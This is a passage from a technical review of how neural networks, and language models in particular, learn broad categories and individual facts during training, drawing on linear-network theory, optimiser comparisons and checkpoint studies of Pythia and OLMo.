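The derivation assumes that training starts from very small weights. According to *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025), if the starting weights have size $\varepsilon$, the weights along the second-strongest mode have a size of order $\varepsilon^{\,1-s_2/s_1}$ by the time the strongest has grown to full size. For the general and animal–plant modes, starting weights of 0.01 give about 0.2, which is too large for a clean separation. Starting weights of one millionth give about 0.01. Natural text must contain a huge number of modes, many of them nearly equal in strength, so even a network that followed the theory might show a smooth curve instead of distinct steps.

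Language models don't start near zero in this sense. Developers choose starting weights that keep signals at a usable size through dozens of layers, and Zhang and colleagues note that changing only a network's starting weights can switch it from learning in stages to learning smoothly. The theory also doesn't cover networks that already have substantial knowledge, so it can't be applied directly to training after pretraining.

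The assumption of slow learning is a less serious problem. The averaging works if the weights change little while the model reads a representative sample of text, even if it never sees the same text twice. But developers raise and lower the learning rate during a run, so the formula's $t$ doesn't correspond to a fixed number of training steps.

A more serious difficulty is that this explanation assumes plain gradient descent, while language models are trained with other optimisers, the rules that turn error signals into weight changes. Adam was the default for years, but some developers have recently adopted Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of each update to 1, using a singular value decomposition or a fast approximation of one, so strong and weak patterns receive equally large updates.

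*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) applies the linear theory to a simplified version of Muon, under which each layer's share of a mode grows at a constant rate. All modes grow together, and each stops when it reaches its own strength, after a time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$, so weak modes finish first. In the canary example, the network would finish the canary–salmon mode first, the animal–plant mode after 1.3 times as long and the general mode after 1.6 times as long.

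They also found that simplified Muon generalised worse than ordinary gradient descent. They built a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all encoding the same simple mapping from four numbers to four vectors, and trained it on 14 of the 49 pairings. With ordinary gradient descent, the network also produced the right answers for the 35 pairings it had never seen. With simplified Muon, it learned the 14 equally well but failed on most of the rest. The result is from a toy problem, but it suggests that learning one mode at a time helps a network find structure shared across cases.

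Learning patterns at similar rates helps when some knowledge is rare. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) shows in a simple model of fact storage that Muon learns the rare items that gradient descent neglects. Adam falls between the two. In the linear experiments of *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025), Adam learned modes more evenly than gradient descent. The Pythia and OLMo developers used Adam or a close variant, so the tendency to learn stronger patterns first may be weaker in their checkpoints than the formula implies. That tendency may not carry over to models trained with Muon.

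### Correlated inputs, non-linear units and missing relations

The theory assumes that inputs never overlap and are all equally common, but words overlap and vary in frequency. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption and find that while the weights are still small, which pattern grows fastest depends only on the input-output correlations, so frequency matters. If the canary appeared ten times as often as each of the other items, the strongest mode would no longer be the general one. It would consist almost entirely of the canary's own three properties, and the network would learn about canaries first.

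Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) bring the theory closest to real text in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They solved the learning equations for a close approximation of word2vec, an older method that gives each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They found that the approximation learns one group of directions at a time, in a way determined by the statistics of the text. However, word2vec has no attention layers and learns one fixed representation per word.

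The staged pattern does not depend on linearity, which looks like the most drastic of the simplifications. Zhang and colleagues explain the stages through saddles, which are settings of the weights where the error is momentarily flat although better settings exist. A network with small starting weights moves from one saddle to the next, and at each one it behaves like a smaller network. This holds for several kinds of network, including some with non-linear units. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot prove a related result for deep networks of a common non-linear type. When such a network leaves its first saddle along the fastest route, a single pattern dominates its deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, the largest singular value of the weights is at least twice the next largest.

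The cause of the stages may differ between types of network, though. In linear networks, the stages come from differences in strength between patterns in the data, but in the simplified attention networks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, they come from random differences between the starting weights of attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another. Some heads start ahead by chance and grow first. The timing of a stage then no longer depends on the data alone, which weakens the premise that developers could predict the order of learning from the training data.

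The last simplification matters most for relational knowledge. Jones and McClelland point out that fully describing Rumelhart and Todd's data takes a three-way table of items, relations and completions, which the linear theory reduces to two dimensions by summing over the relations. The network in the canary example never receives "can" or "has", so it outputs everything it has learned about canaries at once.

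In the collapsed table for a relation like "capital of", each country has one capital and each capital belongs to one country. If all the pairs are equally frequent, the singular values are all the same, and the theory predicts that the network will learn every capital at the same time. If the text mentions France more often than Kenya, the theory predicts that the network will learn Paris before Nairobi. In both cases, no mode represents what France–Paris and Kenya–Nairobi have in common.

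Jones and McClelland trained a small transformer that did receive the relation, and it still learned the stronger modes first. But each training sentence had a single item right before the relation, so the model never had to learn which item the relation applied to. In a sentence like "The robin in the tree has wings", a model has to connect the wings to the robin rather than the tree, and the linear theory has no equivalent of that step.

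## Whether transformers learn meaning in the same order

The linear network in the canary example received all of an item's properties at once and had no attention layers. A language model receives one word at a time, predicts the next one, and uses attention to bring in earlier words. To test whether strong modes still come first under these conditions, Jones and McClelland trained a very small transformer on Rumelhart and Todd's facts. Other researchers have studied models with a billion parameters or more, and several found what looks like the opposite order, with single words first and abstract categories later.

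### A transformer trained on 92 sentences

The training text consists of the 92 true statements in the old data, written as sentences such as "robin can fly". The model is given the item and the relation, and assigns a probability to each of the 36 completions. Three sentences begin with "robin can", so the best prediction gives "grow", "move" and "fly" a probability of one third each. Even a perfect model therefore has a loss of about 103, summed over all the sentences.

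Jones and McClelland split the loss into two parts. Let $p$ be the probability of the completion that actually came next, and let $q$ be the total probability of all the completions that fit the relation. For "has", these include wings, gills and roots. Then

$$-\log p \;=\; -\log q\;-\;\log\frac{p}{q}.$$

The term with $q$ alone, loss-between, is the loss from giving probability to words that can't follow the relation, such as "fly" after "has". Loss-within is the loss from spreading probability over the words that can. Suppose the sentence is "robin has wings", and the model gives 0.2 to "wings" and 0.8 to all the "has" words together. Its loss of 1.61 is then the sum of a loss-between of 0.22 and a loss-within of 1.39. The model can bring loss-between to zero using only the relation word, but it must also use the item to minimize loss-within.

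A model that gave all 36 completions the same probability would have a total loss of about 330. In the transformer, loss-between quickly fell to about 5.6, while loss-within fell only to about 188. Loss-within then declined slowly to the minimum of 103. The model first learned which words follow "can" and how common each is, and only later learned what a robin in particular can do.

The two phases follow from how a transformer is wired. The relation is the last word the model reads before it answers, so its representation can go straight to the output. This short pathway has two weight matrices: $W_e$, which turns each word into a list of numbers called its embedding, and the output matrix $W_{to}$. Information about the item has to come through attention, and this long pathway has two more matrices, $W_v$ and $W_o$. For an item $x_i$ and a relation $x_r$, the network does little more than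 compute

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_{to}\big[\tfrac12\,W_oW_vW_e\,x_i+W_e\,x_r\big]\Big).$$

The square brackets mean rescaling, and softmax turns the result into probabilities. The factor of one half appears because attention stayed evenly split between the two words. A reduced network with little beyond these two pathways had nearly the same loss curves as the full network.

The relation came first partly because it was the word nearest to the one being predicted. If the sentences had ended with the item, as in "among the abilities of the robin is", the item would have had the short pathway. Knowing that "fly" can follow "can" also falls well short of relation-level generalisation. Jones and McClelland expect larger models to start similarly, by predicting each word from the one before it. That may not be all that happens early, because *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent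 Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models' first predictions track similarity of meaning as well as word frequency.

### The modes arrive in order of strength

Jones and McClelland got modes from sentences by summing the probability of each completion for each item across the four relations, then applying singular value decomposition to the resulting table. Of the table's eight modes, the strongest captures the base rates, or how common each completion is regardless of the item. The second separates plants from animals, the third mainly separates birds from fish, and the fourth separates trees from flowers. The fifth captures a difference between red and yellow that recurs in three pairs of items, and the sixth mainly separates the oak from the pine.

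They then measured how much of each mode was present in the model's predictions throughout training. Stronger modes rose earlier and more steeply. The predictions for plants and animals moved apart first, then those for trees and flowers, and finally those for individual trees. These distances grew almost in step with the corresponding modes.

The base rates are a poor test of the theory because they are both the strongest mode and the only one that can use the short pathway. The other seven modes all depend on the long pathway, so differences in strength are a better explanation of their order. The order and shape of the curves agree with the linear theory, but their exact times don't match its formula. The agreement is still encouraging because the theory assumed two weight matrices and squared error, while the long pathway has four matrices and the model minimised the usual language-model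 loss. Jones and McClelland used plain gradient descent on the whole data set, so the experiment doesn't remove the doubts about Adam and Muon.

The transformer also repeated the older network's temporary mistake about pine trees. Its probability for "leaves" after "pine has" rose, peaked just as the oak–pine mode began to grow, and then fell. The linear theory predicts that such an error would start to fade at that point.

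To check how realistic their model was, Jones and McClelland compared its embeddings with those of ten pretrained language models. They measured how similar the eight item words were to one another in each model, and these similarities had an average correlation of 0.73 with those in the small model. This is very weak evidence about the order of learning, because the ten models had finished training and networks can reach the same final structure in different ways. For example, the shallow linear network ends with the same table as the deep one but doesn't learn it in stages. Eight words also make only 28 pairs, and the contrast between plants and animals alone could account for much of the correlation.

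### A theory of modes in ordinary text

Ordinary text doesn't come as a table of items and properties. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, build one from the text itself. Their support matrix $S$ has a row for each word in the vocabulary and a column for each context, meaning a sequence of words that comes before another word. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 if it never does. They then subtract each column's average. With $V$ words in the vocabulary and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, this gives

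$$\tilde{S}=\Big(I-\tfrac{1}{V}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}\Big)S .$$

The modes come from the singular value decomposition of $\tilde S$. Two words are alike in these modes if they can follow the same contexts. In a small set of sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the strongest mode separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals such as trout and eagles.

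The matrix records whether a word follows a context but not how often. Frequency still affects learning indirectly, because a common word usually follows many different contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis work out a case in which half the words follow $R$ contexts each and the other half follow only one. The modes that separate the common words from one another have strength $\sqrt{R}$, and those that separate the rare words have strength 1. With $R=10$, the network learns to tell the common words apart about three times as fast as the rare ones. If each context that precedes a common word counts only $1/R$ as much in the loss, all the modes have equal strength and the network learns them together. A developer could therefore change the order of learning by reweighting the data, at least in this simple setting.

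Their proof that stronger modes come first, at times proportional to $1/s$ as in the linear theory, needs several conditions:

- The network minimises squared error, not the logarithmic loss that language models use.
- Every context has its own vector, which training can adjust freely.
- These vectors are long enough to hold every mode, which a length equal to the vocabulary size guarantees.
- The weights start very small and already point along the modes.

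In simulations, small random starting weights gave similar results, and the order was the same with the logarithmic loss. The free vectors are a bigger departure from real models. They connect "the robin has" with "a robin has" only through the words that follow, whereas a transformer builds both representations from nearly the same words. The theory describes which patterns in the text reduce the loss most, but not which ones the network can learn most easily. In Jones and McClelland's experiment, ease of learning gave the relation its early advantage.

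Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained a two-layer transformer and recorded which kinds of answer it confused. It had learned the broad classes, animals and plants, by the 20th pass through the data. It learned narrower ones, such as "lives in water", between the 40th and the 200th. But these classes come from the animal and plant sentences, which were designed to have a hierarchy.

For natural text, they took 1,000 words and 10,000 frequent contexts from each of two collections, simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Single modes usually had no clear meaning, but combinations of five to seven picked out meaningful groups such as past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. In the stories, two modes were enough to identify verbs, a third separated past from present tense, and another distinguished forms ending in "-ing". The researchers also found meaningful groups in the word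 vectors of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. This evidence all comes from the text's statistics or from a finished model, so it shows what the modes contain but not when a model learns them.

In these samples of real text, the strongest patterns are grammatical, which changes what the theory predicts for a language model. A model that learned patterns in order of strength would learn to tell verbs from other words early, and might take much longer to tell plants from animals.

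### What features look like at successive checkpoints

A billion-parameter model is too large for researchers to build the full matrix and track every mode, so they often use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of hundreds or thousands. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

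In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate autoencoder for each of six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model pretrained mainly on English and Japanese text. They labelled 100 features per checkpoint by hand. After 100 training steps, features responded to seemingly random fragments. By step 10,000, many responded to a single word, such as "known" in English or the word for "equipment" in Japanese. At the end of training, after 988,240 steps, more features responded to an idea in either language, such as passages that define a term.

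Separate autoencoders can show that the mix of features changes, but they can't reliably follow one feature from checkpoint to checkpoint, because even two autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different dictionaries. A crosscoder avoids this problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders to three models of about a billion parameters (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM). They looked for features that help a model make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys are". Pythia's accuracy on such sentences rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

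After 1 billion tokens of training, the features that mattered most for grammatical agreement in Pythia included detectors for the word endings "-ans" and "-ists". By 4 billion, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people, and by the end of training, one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reaction". New features kept appearing long after accuracy had levelled off. BLOOM at first had separate features for some functions in different languages. Later, more features were shared between languages, especially those written in the Latin alphabet, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

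Both studies found that features for particular words appeared before features for abstract categories. Both relied on people's judgement of what a feature means, and Bayazit and colleagues approximated each feature's effect on the model's answers. They also selected features for their effect on choices such as "is" or "are", which depend on grammatical number, so their method was unlikely to pick up a distinction between plants and animals.

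### Do words or broad categories come first?

Inaba and colleagues found that token-level features appeared before concept-level ones, which conflicts with progressive differentiation. They counted a feature as token-level if it responded only to "cat", and as concept-level if it responded to "cat" and its Japanese translation, or to related words such as "cat" and "dog". Under the linear theory, one might expect the feature shared by "cat" and "dog" to appear before the feature for "cat" alone.

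A feature for "cat" doesn't contradict the theory, because it doesn't show that the model has learned what distinguishes cats from dogs. Every word has its own embedding, so a model can register that it has read "cat" while making nearly the same predictions as it would after "dog". The same is true of the linear network, which has a separate input unit for each item from the start but only gradually learns to make different predictions about them.

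Some broad features may also have been labelled "uninterpretable", a category that was largest at the early checkpoints. People can easily recognise a feature for "known", but they might see only noise in one that responds to half the vocabulary because those words tend to occur in similar positions. This is plausible because Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that the strongest modes of real text were hard to interpret individually, but nobody has shown that the early features in the bilingual model were of this kind.

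The late features are often abstract in a different sense. To recognise that a passage defines a term, a model has to combine several words. Word fragments form words, words form phrases and phrases form sentences, so a higher level in this hierarchy spans a longer stretch of text, rather than grouping more items together as it would in a taxonomy.

Artificial grammars make it possible to study composition separately. One such grammar starts from a hidden symbol, expands it into a short string of other symbols, and expands each of those in turn until it produces visible text. Every symbol can expand in $m$ different ways, and each level has $v$ symbols. For some networks, the amount of data needed to learn the rules at level $\ell$, counting from the visible text upwards, grows as

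$$P_\ell\sim v\,m^{\ell+1},$$

so each higher level takes $m$ times as much data as the one below it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports this pattern in a transformer that predicts the next token, whose loss passes through a series of plateaus as it learns one level after another. With real text, *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) found that a model's output stayed coherent over longer and longer stretches as training continued. That model fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

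A model could follow both orders at once, and both can be explained by the model learning strong patterns first. In a taxonomy, broad distinctions usually leave the strongest patterns in the data because many items share them, so learning goes from broad to fine. In composition, the strongest patterns link neighbouring words, while the link between a visible word and the overall structure of a passage is much weaker, so learning goes from small structures to large ones. The mathematics differs, since the grammar result concerns how much data it takes for a pattern to stand out from chance, while the linear theory concerns how fast a known pattern grows inside the network.

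Pythia may learn meaning in the same order. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested when broad word categories become readable from the output matrix, which holds one list of numbers for each token. They took the categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Probes could identify them after 0.4–1.1% of pretraining, or roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues found their word-ending detectors in Pythia in the same period, so broad categories could form without word-level features disappearing first.

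An early date for "animal" would support progressive differentiation only if a narrower distinction, such as birds versus fish, became readable later. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) finds that order in a transformer trained on an artificial grammar with nested word categories. The broadest categories had separated by the 24th of 150 checkpoints, and narrower ones separated later. The evidence is visual, from two-dimensional maps of the word embeddings, and the grammar has a clean hierarchy. To test the prediction in ordinary text, researchers would have to measure how strong each distinction is in the training data and then find when each becomes readable in the same model. They would also have to use words of similar frequency, because "animal" might otherwise come before "finch" only because it is more common.

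### Subjects that appear at different times

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) looked for features that represent academic subjects by running 26,074 exam questions through 25 checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Fewer than 3% of the features they tracked were active at any time in the first 1,000 steps. The share then grew, dropped by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%. Features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the start, while those for history, biology, chemistry and business were inactive until about step 10,000.

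These dates are hard to interpret because Sawmya and colleagues trained their autoencoder only on the final checkpoint. An earlier checkpoint might represent the same distinctions along different directions, and the autoencoder would miss them. The curve therefore shows when the model's activations came to resemble those of the finished model, which could be well after it learned the distinctions.

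Some subjects may appear to be learned earlier because they were assigned more features, which makes it more likely that at least one is active early. This is a simpler explanation than the paper's suggestion that numerical and formal language is especially common in the training text. Another language model had given each feature a short label, and Sawmya and colleagues assigned the feature to every subject whose name was similar enough to that label. The five early subjects got between 12 and 28 features each, and the four late ones between 3 and 7. History had only three: "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions". All three were also assigned to philosophy, so they can't show that the model learned philosophy before history.

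### Irregular changes between OLMo checkpoints

If meaning develops in a smooth sequence of stages, neighbouring checkpoints should also look alike. Ashoff and Rodu (2026), in *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, examined this in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They used 358 example sentences for words with many meanings, such as "break", "run" and "play", and for their synonyms. From the model's embeddings of these words, they computed a topological summary, which describes how the points cluster and connect regardless of how the whole cloud is rotated. This let them compare the overall structure of meaning at different checkpoints without matching individual features.

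Across 15 pretraining checkpoints, the structure tended to change from that of the untrained model, but the amount of change varied irregularly between checkpoints. It stabilized only in mid-training, a shorter phase after the main pretraining run in which the developers gradually lower the learning rate to zero. A likely reason is that a high learning rate keeps making sizeable changes to the weights, some of which later updates undo.

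It isn't clear from the summary which meanings moved. Broad distinctions could have stayed in place while finer ones shifted, so the result is compatible with progressive differentiation. But it does make any claimed order of learning less certain when the claim rests on a few widely spaced checkpoints from one run. For example, the temporary drop in Pythia's active features might be a real reorganisation or an unusual checkpoint. Sawmya and colleagues had only one checkpoint at the bottom of the dip, at step 30,000. Anyone can check this by testing the Pythia checkpoints on either side.

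## How a language model acquires a single fact

Many facts help a model separate plants from animals, but only one establishes that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya. For facts like this, the linear theory predicts little except that models learn frequent ones first. Even that is hard to test in ordinary text, because researchers rarely know how often the training data stated a fact or whether the model could have inferred it from others. Several groups have therefore invented facts and either built a whole training set from them or added them to a real model's training data.

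### Three phases in a population of invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of fictional people. Each person has a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. A biography has one sentence per attribute, in random order, and each sentence gives the name before the attribute, as in "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." The researchers prepared 25 sentence templates for each attribute and, for each person, reserved five of them for testing, so a model couldn't score well by repeating sentences it had seen. Their standard model had eight layers and 44 million parameters.

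They compared the model's loss on the answers with a no-knowledge baseline, the best loss a model could reach if it knew how common every answer was but nothing about any individual. The universities come from a list of 200, all equally likely, so such a model would give each one a probability of 1/200 and have a loss of $\ln 200\approx5.3$. If attribute $k$ has $n_k$ possible values, the baseline for a whole biography is

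$$L_0=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\ln n_k .$$

This comes to about 6.8 with 800 cities (for both birthplace and current city), 200 universities, 100 subjects, 500 companies and about 74,000 dates. A model can get below 6.8 only by learning something about particular people.

Training went through three phases:

1. The loss fell quickly to the baseline, as the model learned how often each answer occurs for each attribute.
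2. The loss stayed at the baseline for a long time, and the model got almost no answers right.
3. The loss fell below the baseline, and accuracy rose as the model learned which attributes belong to whom.

The same phases appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in models with up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention.

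When the loss first reaches the baseline, the model has learned what kind of answer a relation takes but not which answer is correct for each subject. Similarly, Jones and McClelland's transformer at one stage had learned which words follow "can" but not what a robin can do. In a real model, this partial learning is easy to mistake for knowledge of facts. Always answering "Asia" when asked for a country's continent will often be right, while guessing among 800 cities almost never will. Early accuracy on a relation therefore means little unless researchers compare it with the accuracy a model could get from the relation alone.

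The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears in the training data, so one would expect this growth if the model had to read about each person a certain number of times before making progress. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the model needs several biographies of the same person to learn that attributes depend on the name. They also consider whether the plateau comes from a saddle, as plateaus in linear networks do, but the near-proportional growth favours the statistical explanation.

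### The recall circuit forms during the plateau

Earlier research on finished models had worked out roughly how they recall a fact about a person:

1. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token.
2. Feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, use the name to look up what the model has stored about the person.
3. A later attention layer picks out the requested attribute and carries it to the position where the model must produce the answer.

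Until the last step works, the model also has trouble learning what to store. Backpropagation sends the error from predicting "Statistics" back along the model's attention connections. If those connections lead mostly to words such as "holds a degree in", little of the error reaches the name, and the feed-forward layers barely learn to associate the name with "Statistics".

Zucchet and colleagues tested this by separating attention from the rest of the learning. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints. Then they restarted training from the same initial weights, but replaced the new model's attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) with those that a reference checkpoint produced on the same text. The rest of the model learned as usual. Patterns from later in the plateau made it learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed the plateau. Patterns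 from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained model. At that point the reference model's attention was concentrated on the words that identify the attribute, which are all it needs to reach the baseline.

The experiment shows that attention patterns causally affect the length of the plateau, but the evidence for which part of the recall circuit is missing is correlational. Attention from the answer position to the name rose throughout the plateau, while the circuit that gathers the parts of a name had formed within a few hundred steps. Carrying the attribute to the answer therefore seems to be the step that delays learning.

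Once built, the circuit appears to work for everyone in the training data. When some people appeared more often than others, the model left the plateau sooner, presumably because it could build the circuit from the people who appeared most often. When the probability of the $i$-th person appearing was proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the plateau was shortest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. However, the model then learned the rare people more slowly.

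The same runs also produced a kind of hallucination. During the plateau, the model's predictions about people outside the training data matched the baseline, as they should. As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also gave confident wrong answers about people outside the training data, though with less confidence than for people in it. A checkpoint's confidence is therefore poor evidence that it has learned a particular fact, but a rise in confidence about invented people might be a sign that recall has started to work.

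The model loses facts more easily than it loses the circuit. When the researchers trained the finished model only on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed. A tiny network without attention forgot in the same way, which suggests that training on the new people overwrote associations stored in the feed-forward layers.

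### What a single exposure does

The biographies contain almost nothing but facts about people, whereas a real model is trained on a fact once and then on billions of tokens about other things. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, reproduced this by adding invented facts to the pretraining of OLMo. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Then they resumed training from saved checkpoints on OLMo's own data, adding some of the passages to certain batches. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart, and another 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases. The remaining 40 appeared only once.

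Each test measured the log-probability that the model assigned to the correct ending of a sentence. Some sentences came straight from a passage, some were rewordings, and some required the model to combine several statements. For all three types, the log-probability rose within a few steps of each exposure to the passage and then declined until the next one. Each decline cancelled only part of the rise, so the log-probability increased over repeated exposures.

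To measure forgetting, the researchers calculated how much of the total gain remained $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t)=\frac{\ell(t)-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}},\qquad R(t_2)-R(t_1)\approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-probability of the correct ending, and $a$ is the share of the gain that the model loses each time the number of steps grows tenfold. At a rate of 0.21, a model that still has 80% of its gain after 10 steps will have 59% after 100 and 38% after 1,000. Most forgetting therefore happens soon after an exposure, and the remainder fades slowly. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. At the checkpoint that had already read 500 billion tokens, they were:

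| Test sentence | Identical copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the passage | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Combines several statements | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on reworded sentences, but those gains usually faded faster. About 1,000 steps after the exposures stopped, the two groups had reached similar levels. Paraphrases nearly closed the gap between sentences taken from the passage and reworded ones. The model gained least on sentences that combined several statements, but in most conditions it lost these gains more slowly.

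Chang and colleagues also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each exposure then had a larger immediate effect, but the model forgot it faster, at rates of 0.26 to 0.32 at the same checkpoint. By extending the fitted lines, they estimated how many more tokens of training it would take for the model to lose the whole gain. For paraphrased passages tested on their original sentences, this was about 230 billion with the large batch and 3 billion with the small one. They infer that the model never learns a fact that appears less often than a learnability threshold, however long training lasts, because it forgets each exposure before the next.

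The idea is plausible, but the numerical evidence is weak. The researchers followed the large-batch model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, so the estimate of 230 billion is a long extrapolation. The small-batch runs also kept the learning rate of the large-batch runs and reset the optimiser, and each passage made up a larger share of its batch, so batch size alone may not explain the whole difference.

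The larger model gained more from each exposure than a 1-billion-parameter version did, but a checkpoint that had read 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one that had read 170 billion. The latest checkpoint forgot identical copies more slowly only because its learning rate was lower, and the advantage disappeared when all the checkpoints trained at the same rate. The experiment found no period when the model was especially ready to take in a fact, but it could not have detected one before 170 billion tokens, which is already far into training. The 1-billion-parameter model behaved erratically at its earliest checkpoint, which the researchers take as a sign that a model may need a certain amount of training before it can acquire facts reliably.

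These experiments measured log-probabilities, so they don't show how many exposures a model needs before it gives the right answer. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* comes closer to showing this.

In the 2026 paper, invented facts appeared a controlled number of times in the pretraining data of 360-million-parameter models, which then answered multiple-choice questions about those facts. Accuracy rose with the number of exposures, and the curve had a similar overall shape across languages.

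### Facts learned and lost over a whole run

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, tracked how models learn real facts. They trained models on Wikipedia after marking every mention they could find of each person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. This let them count the passages in any interval of training that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps, and counted a fact as learned if the model's answer went from wrong to right and as forgotten if it went from right to wrong.

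The model learned and forgot facts throughout the run. It learned frequent facts more often but also forgot them more often. It forgot 5.2% of the facts in the most frequent group (over 1,000 shared passages) and still learned 8% of those in the rarest group (ten passages or fewer). The higher rate of forgetting among frequent facts may partly be because the model knew more of them and so had more to forget.

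The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest, but the timing varied by relation. It learned most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and most facts about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000. A low learning rate may help by reducing how much each update overwrites, which would fit the slower forgetting that Chang and colleagues saw late in training. However, the end of even the longest LMEnt run is early by Pythia's standards, because that run covered only 21.6 billion tokens, which Pythia had processed by about its tenth regular checkpoint.

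A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, trained for much longer, learned many facts early. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested its checkpoints on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. In English, the model answered about 80% correctly after 209 billion tokens, an eighth of the training studied, and improved little afterwards. The choice of facts explains much of the contrast with LMEnt. Most of the English facts Liu and colleagues tested appeared often in the training data, while Gottesman and colleagues asked mainly about obscure subjects, and their models answered only 7.4% of the questions correctly.

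A model can also learn to predict a single fact, lose the prediction, and recover it. *LensLapse* (2026), which describes a tool for reading predictions from a model's layers, follows a prompt whose correct continuation is "Tokyo" through 38 checkpoints. "Tokyo" first became the most probable word at step 8,000, lost that position for most of the period between steps 12,000 and 56,000, and recovered later. It ranked first at only ten of the 38 checkpoints. Its probability fell to 0.030 at step 32,000 and was only 0.082 at step 143,000, while the probability of "the" peaked in the middle of the run. Gottesman and colleagues counted only right and wrong answers, so some of the forgetting in LMEnt could likewise come from a common word overtaking the answer.

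The training loss is a poor warning sign of such changes. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a pretrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents 100 times. The model's recall of facts from the documents peaked between the third and fifth passes and then collapsed, although its loss on them never rose.

### How far frequency explains the order

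Liu and colleagues estimated how frequent each fact was by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its object. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was weak at 20 and 41 billion tokens, 0.95 at 125 billion, and 0.93 at the end of training. The weak early correlation would fit an initial period in which the model had read many facts but could not yet recall them, although the researchers did not test for such a period.

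Frequency predicts whether the model recalls an individual fact less well than these correlations suggest. Liu and colleagues found that the cut-off that best separated recalled English facts from the rest was 108 documents, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. Since the model got roughly 80% of the English facts right, always predicting success would have done almost as well.

In the other languages, the model also correctly answered many questions about facts that were rare in the training data. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to transfer from English. They found that when the model got a rare fact right, it represented the prompt more like the English version than when it got one wrong. But the correct answers were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a model that knows only the kind of answer will often guess correctly.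 Some of them may therefore not involve transfer.

Counting documents is also a crude measure of exposure, because a document can mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital. How the text refers to the subject and answer may matter too. For the most frequent facts in LMEnt, the text used their names, rather than pronouns or descriptions, more often for questions the model answered correctly than for those it got wrong.

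*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) also examines how evenly a piece of knowledge appears across web text from different years. By the end of pretraining, models did better on test items whose underlying knowledge seemed to vary more in prevalence between years, in 34 of 36 comparisons and by 7.3 points on average. The items were not all facts, and the paper infers prevalence from the probabilities that models assign. Even so, the result suggests that learning may depend on how exposures are distributed as well as on their total number.

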